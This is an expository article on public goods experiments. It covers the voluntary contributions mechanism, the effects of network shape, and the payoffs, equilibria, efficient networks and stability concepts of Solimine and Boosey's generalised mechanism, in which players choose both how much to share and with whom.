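# Endogenous network formation in public goods experiments and the generalised voluntary contributions mechanism

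## The public goods game and what changes when people choose their links

A public good, such as clean air or a street light, is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped to pay for it, so each person has a reason to let others pay. Economists study this problem with public goods experiments. Volunteers, in a laboratory or online, receive a small budget of tokens and decide how many to give up for the benefit of a group. At the end, the experimenter usually converts their tokens into money.

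In the standard public goods game, the experimenter decides who belongs to the group, and every contribution benefits every member. In newer experiments, players may choose whom their contributions benefit, whose contributions they use, or which partners they keep from one round to the next. Economists call the network that results from these choices endogenous, in contrast to a fixed network that the experimenter imposes. A central example is the generalised voluntary contributions mechanism, in which each player decides both how much to share and with whom. Solimine and Boosey (2024) tested it on groups of four in *Strategic Formation of Collaborative Networks*.

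### The standard game

The standard game is the voluntary contributions mechanism, or VCM. Each of n players receives z tokens and splits them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account is worth one token to its owner. A token in the group account pays m tokens to every member of the group, the contributor included. A player i who contributes cᵢ therefore earns

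πᵢ = z − cᵢ + m (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The number m is the marginal per capita return, or MPCR. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, define it as the benefit a person gets from moving one token into the group account, divided by what the move costs her. A dilemma arises when m is less than 1 and n times m is more than 1, because the contributor then loses on each token she gives while the group gains.

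Take four players with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. A contributed token costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4 to her, a loss of 0.6. It also pays 0.4 to each of the other three, so the group receives 1.6 for it. One player's earnings in a single round look like this:

| What each of the other three contributes | She contributes 0 | She contributes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 20 |
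| 20 | 44 | 32 |

She earns 12 more tokens in every row by giving nothing, so contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, the best reply to anything the others might do. Yet if all four follow it, they earn 20 tokens each, compared with 32 each if they all contribute everything.

Repeating the game does not change the prediction if everyone knows which round is the last. If that is round ten, nobody has a selfish reason to contribute in it. Nobody can then expect a reward in round ten for contributing in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Isaac, Walker and Williams call the result complete free riding, and experimenters compare people's behaviour with this benchmark.

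### What people do in it

Boosey (2013), in *Essays on Information, Competition, and Cooperation*, writes that average contributions usually start at around half the endowment and fall steadily from round to round, generally without reaching zero.

The level of contributions depends on the marginal per capita return (MPCR). Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four with groups of ten. Larger groups contributed less when the MPCR fell as the group grew, as happens when a good gets crowded. When the MPCR stayed the same, they found no evidence that group size alone reduced contributions. With Williams, they later extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. At an MPCR of 0.3, these large groups put more into the group account than the small ones did, and at 0.75, size made no discernible difference.

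Most of the games in those later data ran over several weeks for extra course credit, and the software entered a zero for any student who failed to log in. In the groups of 100, these zeros made up 35 to 45% of decisions in the later rounds, so most of the complete free riding there (37 to 39% of players in round ten) may have been absence. Absence was even more common in groups of four at the low MPCR, which could explain part of the gap between small and large groups. But contributions were higher still in three sessions in which 40 people played for cash in a single sitting, so the main result probably stands. The result matters for networks because a player who adds a recipient may be either enlarging the group at a constant MPCR or diluting what each person gets, and only dilution has been found to reduce contributions.

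People differ a great deal, and many are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Conditional cooperation is the first of three topics in Chaudhuri's (2025) survey of research since 1995, *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments*. Such reciprocity is only one possible motive for giving. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) also reviews concern for how payoffs are distributed, aversion to guilt, and the wish to look good to oneself or others.

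Conditional cooperation is also one explanation for the decline. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) argue that this cooperation is imperfect because many people want to contribute somewhat less than others do. Suppose everyone in a group contributes 90% of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If they all start at 10 tokens, contributions fall to 9, then 8.1, and reach about 3.5 ten rounds after the first, even though nobody is an outright free rider.

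Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) disagree, arguing in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...* that players mostly learn from experience that contributing loses them money. Economists have not settled the question, which affects how much to expect from letting people choose their links. A disappointed conditional cooperator might keep contributing if she could play with other contributors, but someone who has learned that contributing loses money will keep withholding unless the choice of links changes the payoffs.

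Average curves can also be misleading. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) covers ten-round games in fixed groups of five in 134 Honduran villages. The groups diverged toward lasting low or high levels of cooperation, so an average over all of them may describe few of them.

One remedy for the decline is to let players punish each other. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and Watts (2025) tested this across 360 versions of the game and found that punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on payoffs ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% loss. A different kind of remedy is to change who is linked to whom.

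### Describing a network

A network consists of players and the links between them. A directed link carries benefits one way, so player 1's contribution might benefit player 4 without player 4's contribution benefiting player 1. An undirected link carries benefits both ways. Two players who share a link are neighbours.

A table of zeros and ones can hold any network of this kind. Put a 1 in a player's row wherever her contributions benefit the player in that column, and a 0 everywhere else. Here is an example with four players:

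| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Player 2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Player 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 shares with players 2 and 3. Players 2 and 4 share with player 1. Player 3 shares with nobody, although she benefits from player 1's contribution. The sum of a player's row is her number of outgoing links, or people to whom she gives access to her contribution. The sum of her column is the number of people whose contributions reach her. In an undirected network the two sums are equal, and this number is the player's degree. The diagonal holds zeros by convention, even though a contributor gets a return on her own tokens.

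The standard VCM is the network with a 1 in every place off the diagonal. On any other undirected network the payoff formula needs one change, which is that the sum covers only the player and her neighbours:

πᵢ = z − cᵢ + m (cᵢ + the contributions of i's neighbours)

### When the experimenter fixes the network

If conditional cooperators encourage one another, the shape of a network should affect cooperation. They should keep cooperating for longer where a player's neighbours are also linked to each other. Network researchers measure this with the clustering coefficient, which is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours that are linked, averaged over all players.

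Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested the argument with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each game had 24 players and ten rounds, with 10 points per player per round and an MPCR of 0.4. Every player had the same five neighbours throughout and saw after each round what each of them had contributed. All the networks looked the same to a player, but they differed in how her neighbours were linked to other people. One network consisted of four separate groups of six, with everyone in a group linked to everyone else in it, which gave a clustering coefficient of 1. A random network had the lowest coefficient, 0.09, and three more networks lay in between.

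Network shape had no significant effect on average contributions. Over 23 games, the smallest P-value for any round was 0.17. The differences that did appear were already present in the first round, before the network could have influenced anyone. Cassar had earlier reported significant differences between network shapes in an experiment with 18 players in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each person either cooperates or defects). Suri and Watts point out that most of the difference in that experiment was also present from the start.

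With only three to eight games per network, the test could have missed a moderate effect. A second set of 30 games provides more persuasive evidence and shows why the network's shape might not matter. Without telling the participants, Suri and Watts had a computer play four of the 24 positions and contribute either everything or nothing in every round. They placed these "seeds" so that nearly every human player had exactly one as a neighbour. The other 20 players contributed more when the seeds gave everything and less when they gave nothing, so people did cooperate conditionally. But the effect was no larger in the highly clustered networks. Clustering made a seed's neighbours behave more like each other, but they reinforced low contributions as readily as high ones.

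A third set of 20 games tested whether cooperation spreads. Suri and Watts placed the four generous seeds in two adjacent pairs, so that some players had two of them as neighbours and others were two steps away. Players two steps away contributed slightly less than players in the same positions in games without seeds. Players with two generous neighbours contributed more than those with none but less than those with one, which suggests they were tempted to free ride when others were already giving plenty. The results conflict with Fowler and Christakis's well-known claim that cooperation spreads through three degrees of separation. However, their data came from groups that the experimenters reshuffled after every round, so "distance" partly reflects the passage of time.

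*Conditional cooperation in network public goods experiments* (Boosey, 2017) used a smaller and simpler network, a circle on which each player benefits only from her own contribution and those of her two neighbours. The 72 participants, in groups of six, each played four matches of 15 rounds with 100 tokens a round. Boosey's thesis gives the MPCR as 0.6, while the poster version gives 0.4. With three people benefiting from each token, either figure creates a social dilemma. Average contributions fell from just over half the endowment to about 20%, much as in the standard game.

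How much of this was conditional cooperation depends on how the cases are classified. The poster classifies 135 of the 288 cases (72 people in four matches each) as conditional cooperation, or 47%, and leaves 73 unclassified. The thesis counts 161, or 56%, but it includes everyone who was neither close to zero nor close to full contribution in at least two of rounds 12 to 14. The lower figure seems safer. The classes are not fixed traits, since over half the participants changed class between matches in which they saw different information about other players. Boosey also found that, in the same game, people who saw others' average payoffs contributed significantly less than people who saw others' average contributions.

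On the circle, free riding spread further than full contribution. In groups with a single free rider, contributions decayed faster the closer a player sat to him. In groups with a single full contributor, sitting close only slowed or delayed the usual decline and never raised others to full contribution. This last result fits what Suri and Watts found for generous seeds. They could not have seen whether free riding spreads, because they planted no stingy seeds in the games where they tested for spreading. The evidence on free riding is weaker in one respect than evidence from computer seeds, which cannot respond to other players. Boosey classified participants as free riders afterwards by their own decisions, so a player may have been classified as one partly because of how her neighbours behaved.

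These results come from linear games in which everyone has the same number of links, and they may not hold in other games. In *Social preferences on networks*, Rezaei, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2024) experimentally tested a game of Bramoullé and Kranton's in which each further unit of the good is worth less than the one before. A player who gets enough from her neighbours then has no reason to add anything, and someone at the centre of a star network is in a very different position from someone at its edge. Most investments were close to what theory predicts for players who care only about their own payoffs. A network can also determine what people see without affecting who benefits. In *Public goods and decay in networks*, Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and colleagues (2014) model groups in which everyone benefits from every contribution, but each person sees only what her neighbours contributed.

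### When the links are the players' own

A player on a fixed network who dislikes what a neighbour is doing can respond only by changing her own contribution, which affects all her neighbours. In the earlier example of four players with 20 tokens, if three contribute everything and the fourth nothing, and one of the three then stops contributing in protest, the free rider loses 8 tokens, but so does each of the two remaining contributors. Experiments on fixed networks cannot show what she would have done if she could have targeted the free rider alone. The freedom to choose links might raise cooperation in at least three ways.

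A contributor might choose who benefits from her contributions. Suppose the three contributors stop sharing with the free rider but keep sharing with one another, at the same return of 0.4 each. They still earn 24 each, while the free rider's earnings drop from 44 to 20. (In Solimine and Boosey's game the contributors would also gain, since each token's proceeds are divided equally among fewer people.) The temptation to free ride remains within a single round, because a contributor who stopped giving while the other two still shared with her would earn 36 instead of 24. So if excluding free riders encourages contributions, it does so through what people expect to happen in later rounds.

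In some games a link commits two people to play with each other, and cutting it ends the relationship for both. The person who leaves stops subsidising a free rider and can look for a better partner. In Solimine and Boosey's interpretation of an experiment by Rand and colleagues, people who could change their ties used this to improve their set of partners, and efficiency rose. The fear of losing partners may keep contributions up even in rounds when nobody cuts a link.

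Sorting, the tendency of cooperative people to end up with one another, can raise contributions without changing how any individual responds to others. In a simple example, four people each contribute whatever the other members of their group averaged in the last round, and four others never contribute. If each group has two of each type, the cooperators' contributions fall from 20 to 6.7 to 2.2 and on towards zero. If the four cooperators are grouped together, they keep contributing 20. But people who match each other's contributions can also do so at a low level. Boosey's thesis includes groups made up entirely of players he classed as conditional cooperators, and their average contributions still declined to less than half the endowment.

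An experiment that only compares chosen links with fixed ones measures these effects together. Separating them requires data on whether the same person treats different recipients differently, whether contributions rise before anyone has cut a link, and whether the people in cooperative clusters were already more cooperative when they arrived. Aiming contributions at particular people also depends on what players can see. A player who knows only the total she received cannot favour the people who sent it, and in the baseline condition of Solimine and Boosey's experiment, players learned only this total.

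## The generalised voluntary contributions mechanism: payoffs, equilibrium and efficient networks

Solimine and Boosey want their game to capture situations such as a researcher dividing her attention among several sets of co-authors. Her effort benefits them, but it is limited, so each project gets less as she takes on more.

### The payoff

Each player has z tokens. Player i contributes cᵢ of them, keeps the rest, and names any number of the other n − 1 players as recipients, from none to all. Call the number of recipients dᵢ. In the standard game the MPCR was a fixed number. Here it is a function, m(dᵢ), of how many recipients she names. Every token she contributes pays m(dᵢ) to her and the same amount to each recipient, so she earns

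πᵢ = z − cᵢ + m(dᵢ) cᵢ + (the sum of m(dⱼ) cⱼ over all players j who named i)

In the model, m(d) must be below 1 whenever there is at least one recipient, so a contributor with recipients always loses something on her own tokens. With no recipients, m(0) equals 1, so she gets back exactly what she contributes and cannot produce a gain alone.

In the experiment, groups had four players with 20 tokens each. The experimenters multiplied every contribution by 1.6 and divided the proceeds equally among the contributor and her d recipients, so the MPCR was 1.6/(d + 1). In the worked example in the participants' instructions, a player keeps 10 tokens and contributes 10 with one recipient, which returns 8 to her. She also receives 10.67 from player X, who contributes 20 and names her and one other recipient, and 8 from player Y, who contributes 10 and names only her. She earns 36.67 in total.

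Equal division means that she can favour one recipient over another within a round only by leaving someone out. *Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) proves that a stable network exists in a public-good game where links can instead differ in strength and each person has a limited budget.

The standard VCM is the special case in which everyone has to name everyone else. Then dᵢ is n − 1 for every player, so m(dᵢ) is the same constant for all and the payoff formula becomes the standard one. With four players and a multiplier of 1.6, the constant is 0.4.

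### What it costs to share

The number of recipients makes a large difference to the giver. This is what happens when she contributes all 20 tokens, which become 32:

| Recipients | MPCR | Each beneficiary gets | Cost to the giver | The others get in total | Gain to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 10.67 | 9.33 | 21.33 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 12 |

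The group gains 12 tokens in every row. That gain requires one recipient, and adding more only redistributes it. When the giver adds a second recipient, that recipient gets 10.67 tokens, half from the giver and half from the first recipient.

This affects how to interpret the number of links people form. A mildly altruistic player values a token held by anyone else at some fraction of a token of her own. Sharing with one person costs her 4 tokens and gives the other person 16, so she will do it if that fraction is above one quarter. Adding a second recipient costs her another 5.33 tokens and raises the others' total by exactly 5.33, so she would do it only if she valued other people's tokens at least as much as her own. A player whose fraction is between one quarter and one, and who doesn't care how the others' earnings are distributed, will therefore share everything with exactly one person.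 People who name few recipients in an experiment are not necessarily selfish or trying to exclude anyone.

The table also shows why this game is hard to compare with the standard one. In the standard VCM with the same multiplier, a player has only the bottom row, where contributing a token costs her 0.6, whereas a player who can choose her recipients can give at a cost of 0.2 per token. Isaac, Walker and Williams found that the MPCR affects contributions, so the lower cost could partly explain any higher contributions in the generalised game. Solimine and Boosey's laboratory test avoids this problem because both conditions use the generalised game and differ only in what players can see.

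### Why theory predicts no sharing

The payoff can be rearranged to separate what a player controls from what she doesn't:

πᵢ = z − (1 − m(dᵢ)) cᵢ + (what the others send her)

Her actions in a round do not change the last term in that round. The middle term is a loss whenever she shares anything, because m(dᵢ) is then below 1. So a player who cares only about her own money does best by sharing nothing, whatever the others do.

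Solimine and Boosey state this result as a unique Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. The outcome is unique, since no tokens pass between players in any equilibrium, but the choices are unique only if a zero contribution and an empty recipient list count as the same act. A player who contributes nothing earns the same whichever names she puts on her list. With four players, each has eight possible lists, so there are 4,096 equilibria in which nobody contributes. A player with an empty list would get back every token she contributed, so she would earn the same however many she contributed. The experiment's rules remove this second ambiguity by making a player without recipients keep all 20 tokens.

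None of this changes the prediction, but it matters for counting links, because naming someone on a list benefits nobody if the person who made the list contributes zero.

### Which networks are efficient

Solimine and Boosey call an outcome efficient if no other outcome gives the players more money in total. A token contributed with d recipients pays m(d) to each of d + 1 people, the contributor included. Call the total k(d), so that k(d) = (d + 1) m(d). The group's earnings are then

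the sum over all players of z + (k(dᵢ) − 1) cᵢ

Each player's part of this sum depends only on her own choices. The group therefore earns the most when every player picks the number of recipients that gives the highest k and, if that k is above 1, contributes everything. Solimine and Boosey distinguish three cases, based on how k changes with the number of recipients.

In a purely congestive game, k is a constant between 1 and 2, so adding recipients splits the same proceeds into smaller shares, as in the experiment. Because k is below 2, a player with a single recipient gets back less than she contributes.

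In a subcongestive game, k falls as the number of recipients rises. The MPCR drops faster than it would under equal division, so some of the value is lost when more people share it. With a single recipient, k again lies between 1 and 2.

In a supercongestive game, k rises with the number of recipients, so the MPCR drops more slowly than under equal division, or does not drop at all. For each d, k(d) has to stay between 1 and d + 1, or the contributor would no longer lose on the tokens she contributes.

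Crowding is most harmful in subcongestive games, so the names are easy to mix up. The next table gives the MPCR for each case, with the total value of a contributed token in brackets. The first column of values comes from the experiment, and the other two are hypothetical, for comparison.

| Recipients | Pure congestion | Subcongestion | Supercongestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 (1.6) | 0.80 (1.6) | 0.80 (1.6) |
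| 2 | 0.53 (1.6) | 0.50 (1.5) | 0.70 (2.1) |
| 3 | 0.40 (1.6) | 0.35 (1.4) | 0.65 (2.6) |

Under pure congestion, the group's total earnings do not depend on the number of recipients, as long as there is at least one. A network can therefore be efficient if and only if it has no isolated players. This is true of 2,401 of the 4,096 networks that four players can form. In each of these, the group can earn the maximum of 128 tokens, but only if everyone contributes her whole endowment. Each isolated player reduces what the group can earn by 12 tokens.

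Under subcongestion, k is highest with one recipient, so every player should name exactly one person. There are 81 such networks with four players. Under supercongestion, k is highest when a player shares with all n − 1 others, so only the complete network is efficient.

The cases also differ in whether the number of recipients that is best for the contributor is also best for the group. In all three columns of the table, someone who has decided to contribute 20 tokens loses least by naming only one recipient. Under subcongestion this is also best for the group, and under pure congestion the number of recipients doesn't affect the group's total. In the supercongestive example, however, naming all three others would raise the total value of her contribution from 32 tokens to 52 but increase her own loss from 4 to 7, so even someone willing to contribute might name too few recipients.

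This conflict disappears if the MPCR stays constant, because adding recipients doesn't reduce the giver's own return. If the MPCR rises with the number of recipients, which Solimine and Boosey call the anticongestive case, adding people increases her return. A constant MPCR of 0.4 falls just outside their definition of supercongestion, because a token shared with one person is worth only 0.8 in total. The complete network is still efficient in a group of four, where a token shared with everyone is worth 1.6.

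### Efficient networks can be unfair

An efficient network can give its members very different payoffs. Suppose that players 2, 3 and 4 share everything with player 1, who shares everything with player 2. Each player gets 16 tokens back from her own contribution. Player 1 receives another 48, for a payoff of 64, and player 2 receives another 16, for a payoff of 32. Players 3 and 4 receive nothing more. The total of 128 is the maximum under the experiment's rules, yet players 3 and 4 would each have earned 20 by keeping their tokens.

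In three more balanced networks, everyone earns 32 if all contribute everything. The players can split into two pairs who share with each other, so that each player gets 16 from her own contribution and 16 from her partner's. They can form a one-way ring, in which player 1 shares with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4 and 4 with 1, so that each gets 16 from her own contribution and 16 from that of the player who shares with her. Or they can all share with everyone, so that each gets 8 from each of the four contributions.

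When everyone shares, players earn the same in a pair, the ring and the complete network, but the gain from stopping differs. A player who stops sharing while the others continue earns 36 tokens in a pair or the ring, a gain of 4, and 44 in the complete network, a gain of 12. In a single round, selfish players would stop sharing in all three. In a longer game, their choice depends on what they stand to lose later.

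### If the game might always continue

Suppose that the game continues with probability δ after every round, so no round is known to be the last. Suppose also that players retaliate permanently, so everybody shares fully until someone stops, and then nobody shares again. Solimine and Boosey do not analyse this version, so the calculation that follows is not from their paper.

A player who stops sharing gains something once. In every later round that takes place, she then earns 20 tokens instead of 32 and so loses 12. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). She has no reason to stop as long as

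gain from stopping ≤ 12 × δ/(1 − δ)

In a pair, the gain is 4, so cooperation can survive if players expect at least a third of a further round on average, which corresponds to a continuation probability of 1/4. In the complete network, the gain is 12, which requires at least one further round on average, or a probability of 1/2. If the four players form a circle and each shares with both neighbours, the gain is 9.33 and the minimum probability is 7/16. The threat to stop sharing is credible because a selfish player does best by sharing nothing once everyone else has stopped.

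In each of the three cases, the minimum probability equals the giver's cost divided by what she receives from the others, for example 4/16 in a pair and 12/24 in the complete network. So when players choose how many people to share with, they also determine how likely the game must be to continue for cooperation to be worthwhile.

The ring has the same minimum δ as a pair, 1/4, if everyone retaliates at once, but that is a strong assumption if people see only what they receive. When player 1 stops sharing, player 2 notices and stops in the next round, then player 3 stops, then player 4. Player 1 saves 4 tokens a round from the start but loses 16 a round only from three rounds later. Cooperation then requires δ³ ≥ 1/4, or δ of at least about 0.63. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain in a ring than in two pairs, even though both pay 32, because players in a ring cannot directly punish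 the person who stopped sharing with them.

Players can retaliate permanently without knowing who stopped contributing. In the complete network, when one person stops, the amount each of the others receives falls from 24 tokens to 16, which is enough to trigger the collapse. In a pair, it falls from 16 tokens to nothing. So players would have enough information for this kind of retaliation even in the baseline condition of Solimine and Boosey's experiment, where they see only the total they receive.

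Without names, players cannot exclude the person who stopped contributing. If they know who it was, the other three can drop her and go on sharing among themselves. Under pure congestion, each of the three still earns 32, because the proceeds of their contributions now go to three people instead of four. The excluded player earns 20, the same as if everyone had stopped, so her punishment is just as severe, but the others lose nothing compared with full cooperation. Threatening to exclude her is also more believable than threatening that everyone will stop, because three people who could earn 32 each have little reason to carry out a threat that leaves them with 20. If δ is high enough to sustain cooperation among four players, it is also high enough for the remaining three, who need a δ of only 7/16.

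Names should also help players find each other in the first place. These are reasons to expect that information about who shared will increase cooperation, although the calculation does not give the size of the effect. Sharing nothing is also an equilibrium however likely the game is to continue, because a player who expects nothing from the others loses nothing by not sharing.

In theory, a known last round removes this support for sharing, by the same backward reasoning as in the standard game. Participants in Solimine and Boosey's experiment knew that each part lasted 15 rounds, so any sharing has to come from something other than selfish players' concern for the future, such as social preferences, mistakes, or uncertainty about whether others are selfish.

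Evidence from the standard VCM suggests the known ending matters, mostly as it approaches. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024), 180 students played in fixed groups of four with five tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.5. In one version, the experimenters rolled a die after every round and ended the game if it showed a six. In the other two, players knew the number of rounds in advance, which was 6 in one and 11 in the other.

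By the same calculation as above, full cooperation in that game requires a continuation probability of only 1/3, and the actual probability was 5/6. Yet contributions began at about half the endowment in all three versions and were similar until about round five. After round seven, they fell to around half a token in the 11-round game and recovered to about 2.5 tokens in the game with the random ending. The last figure comes from few groups, since only about four of the 15 would be expected to reach round eight at that continuation probability.

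Across all rounds, Anderson and colleagues found significantly higher contributions with the random ending. They also report that two earlier public goods studies, by Tan and Wei and by Lugovskyy and colleagues, found no significant difference over all rounds. Evidently, a continuation probability above the minimum makes full cooperation possible but does not ensure it. In the early rounds, people also share when in theory they should not, so the thresholds for the generalised game help identify fragile networks but poorly predict how much people will give.

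The thresholds also complicate comparisons between groups of different sizes. At a multiplier of 1.6, a group of four and a pair differ not only in size but also in the minimum discount factor needed to sustain cooperation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) address this problem in an experiment on group size by holding that minimum constant for any number of players.

### Stability when people care about more than money

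Selfish players would share nothing, so Solimine and Boosey need another concept to describe networks that people with social preferences might settle on. They assume that a player's satisfaction is her earnings multiplied by a weight θ₁, plus a social term βᵢ. The social term, which they later estimate from the experiment, can stand for altruism, a wish to return favours, or anything else that depends on who shares what with whom.

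They call a network and its contributions behaviourally Nash stable if, for every player, (1) no other recipient list would make her more satisfied, given her contribution and what everyone else is doing, and (2) she does not want to change her contribution, given her list. For someone who contributes part of her endowment, the second condition means that the social value of one more token equals its weighted cost, θ₁(1 − m(dᵢ)). For someone who contributes nothing, the cost must be higher than the value, and for someone who contributes everything, it must be lower.

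If two selfish players share everything with each other, the pair is unstable because either could save 4 tokens by stopping. The pair is behaviourally stable, even if there is only one round, when returning a favour gives each player satisfaction worth more than 0.2 tokens to her for every token she contributes. Neither player then wants to cut her contribution, drop the other, or add a recipient who gave her nothing, since adding one would cost 5.33 tokens and return no favour.

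Economists more often use pairwise stability, a concept from Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. It applies to mutual links, which need the consent of both people to form but which either can end alone. A network is pairwise stable if nobody would gain by cutting one of her links and no two unlinked people would both like to be linked. (If one of them would gain and the other doesn't mind, they count as wanting the link.)

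The two concepts differ mainly in that a mutual link ties giving to receiving. Consent matters less, because nobody in the generalised VCM would refuse to be named as a recipient, since recipients benefit without giving anything up. If Solimine and Boosey's links were mutual and everyone with a link had to contribute 20 tokens, a selfish player would keep the link to her only partner, because cutting it would lower her payoff from 32 tokens to 20 instead of raising it to 36.

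A player would also want more links. Starting from two separate pairs, if a player linked to someone in the other pair, both would earn 37.33, while their original partners would fall to 26.67. With four players and these payoffs, any two unlinked players would both gain by linking, so the only pairwise stable network is the complete one. Everyone then earns 32 again, because under pure congestion extra links do not reduce the total.

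In Jackson and Wolinsky's co-authorship model, new links reduce the value of existing ones. Each researcher splits her time equally among her projects, and two co-authors also benefit from a synergy that weakens as either takes on more projects. If researcher i has nᵢ projects, her project with j is worth 1/nᵢ + 1/nⱼ + 1/(nᵢnⱼ) to her. With an even number of researchers, separate pairs are efficient and everyone gets 3. But if two members of different pairs start a project together, each of them gets 3.25 and their original partners drop to 2. With four researchers, such moves continue until all of them work with one another and get only 2.33 each. This happens because researchers only partly take into account the harm a new link does to their existing co-authors.

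With one-way links, congestion has the opposite effect. Each recipient a player adds lowers her own payoff and brings her no direct benefit, so a selfish player names too few people, and only social preferences can make her name more. Whether we should expect too many links or too few therefore depends on whether a link benefits the player who makes it.

Solimine and Boosey describe behavioural stability as more restrictive than pairwise stability because a player can change any number of her links at once. It is more restrictive in that respect, but neither concept implies the other. For selfish players, the network with no sharing is behaviourally stable, but it is not pairwise stable in the version with mutual links, because any two people would gain by linking. The complete network, with everyone contributing, is pairwise stable but not behaviourally stable.

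They see a closer parallel in a concept from Badev (2019). *Nash Equilibria on (Un)Stable Networks* models teenagers who choose their friends and whether to smoke. It assumes that a person can reconsider her behaviour and her links to at most k − 1 other people at the same time, because there are too many possibilities to consider them all. With ten people, each has about 1,000 combinations of behaviour and friends to choose from. If k is 2, the result is always pairwise stable. If k equals the number of people, each person can revise all her links at once. Friendships still need consent, unlike links in the generalised VCM.

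Badev's example shows why it matters how much a person can change at a time. One student always smokes, another never does, and a third wants exactly one friend, who should behave as she does. Suppose the third student smokes and is friends with the first, but would slightly prefer not to smoke. To become a non-smoker with a non-smoking friend, she has to quit, drop the first student and befriend the second at the same time. If she can change only one link at a time, she will keep smoking and stay friends with the first student.

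Behavioural Nash stability, as Solimine and Boosey define it, has a similar weakness because its two conditions test the recipient list and the contribution separately. Suppose an altruist values others' tokens at 0.4 of her own, and currently names all three other players and contributes nothing. Changing her list alone has no effect, because there is nothing to share. Contributing to all three isn't worth it to her, since each token would cost her 0.6 and bring her satisfaction worth only 0.48. Her choice therefore counts as stable, even though she would lose only 4 tokens and gain satisfaction worth 6.4 if she named one person and contributed 20.

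A group in which nobody shares can pass both tests however generous its members are, because links and tokens have value only in combination. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (Sadler and Golub, 2021) defines a stricter version of pairwise stability, under which nobody may gain by changing her action and dropping any of her links at the same time. That would not help the altruist if she started with an empty list, since she would have to add a link. A full Nash equilibrium, in which she can change her whole list and her contribution together, would rule out both cases. This gap in Solimine and Boosey's definition does not affect their estimates of people's preferences, which assume that players choose recipients and contributions jointly.

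## Modelling choices: who makes a link, what it carries and when it is made

The generalised VCM combines several design choices that other experimenters make differently. Each choice affects what a selfish player would do, so a finding from one game with links may not hold in another.

### Who can make a link

In the generalised VCM, links are outgoing, so the contributor decides who benefits. Solimine and Boosey point out that earlier work on public goods with chosen links let the beneficiaries choose the links instead. In Galeotti and Goyal's model, for example, people pay for access to what others have produced.

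Suppose a player has produced a good that would be worth 10 tokens to another player, and opening a link costs 3. If the link is incoming, the user pays for it, so a selfish user opens it and gains 7 tokens. This doesn't require the producer to be generous, but she also can't exclude a free rider. If the link is outgoing, the producer pays for it, so a selfish producer won't open it, although it would raise the pair's total earnings by the same 7 tokens.

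Because mutual links need consent, a producer can refuse a free rider or demand something in return. Carrillo and Gaduh, in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, tested mutual links with groups of six. The groups tended to settle on a pairwise stable network if one existed, and otherwise did not settle. People were more likely to act against their immediate interest when doing so left them with too many links, which they could later cut without anyone's consent.

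In *Network formation and efficiency in linear-quadratic games*, Horvath (2024) combined these rules. Either player can start a link, and whoever starts it pays for it, but both then benefit from each other's effort. If both start the same link, both pay, although one payment would have been enough.

### What a link carries

A link can bring a player money as well as access to a good. Van Leeuwen, Offerman and Schram (2020, *Competition for status creates superstars*) modified Galeotti and Goyal's game by giving players a bonus for each incoming link. Without the bonus, a producer gains nothing when others use her contribution, so she has no reason to attract them.

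Links can also carry information. In the experiment in *Transmission and use of information in network games* (Currarini, Feri and colleagues, 2023), linked players see each other's private clues about an unknown number before they act. If players can punish only the people they are linked to, a link also exposes them to punishment, so someone who plans to free ride has a reason to avoid it.

One link can do several of these things. In the information condition of Solimine and Boosey's experiment, a link transfers tokens and reveals the sender's identity to the recipient, so a small gift can work as an invitation to cooperate.

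### When players choose their links

Players in the generalised VCM choose their recipients and contributions simultaneously, so Solimine and Boosey's experiment does not test what happens when people form links first and then decide how much to give.

If everyone saw the recipient lists before contributing, naming someone would be a visible offer. Selfish players would ignore it, because they would contribute nothing anyway. But people who like to return favours might respond in the first round, when players in the simultaneous game know nothing about each other.

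Choosing links after contributions would change the incentives more. Suppose three players contribute all 20 of their tokens and then share with everyone who did the same. If the fourth player also contributes 20 and shares with all three, she gives up 12 tokens and receives 24. She therefore gains from contributing even in a single round, provided the others are willing to name her as a recipient, which still costs them money. In the simultaneous game, they can react to her contribution only in the next round.

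If a player contributes more and adds a recipient in the same round, the timing also makes it impossible to tell whether the link led to the larger contribution.

Solimine and Boosey conclude that letting people change their network isn't enough to sustain efficient outcomes over the long term. They contrast this with the gains that Rand and colleagues found in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their conclusion may hold only when players choose their outgoing links afresh every round. Brown's working paper, *Local Public Goods in Dynamic Networks*, studied a repeated game in which players could revise their network over time. Many groups formed complete networks, and their play was largely consistent with cooperation on efficient outcomes.

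### Costs, budgets and how contributions combine

Many of these games have a fixed fee per link, but in the generalised VCM the cost of a link depends on how much the player contributes. Adding a second recipient costs her 5.33 tokens if she contributes 20, but only 0.27 if she contributes one. Someone who gives very little can link to everybody almost for free, so a dense network may involve little sharing. With a fixed fee, a small contributor pays as much per link as a large one, so the number of links means something different in the two kinds of game.

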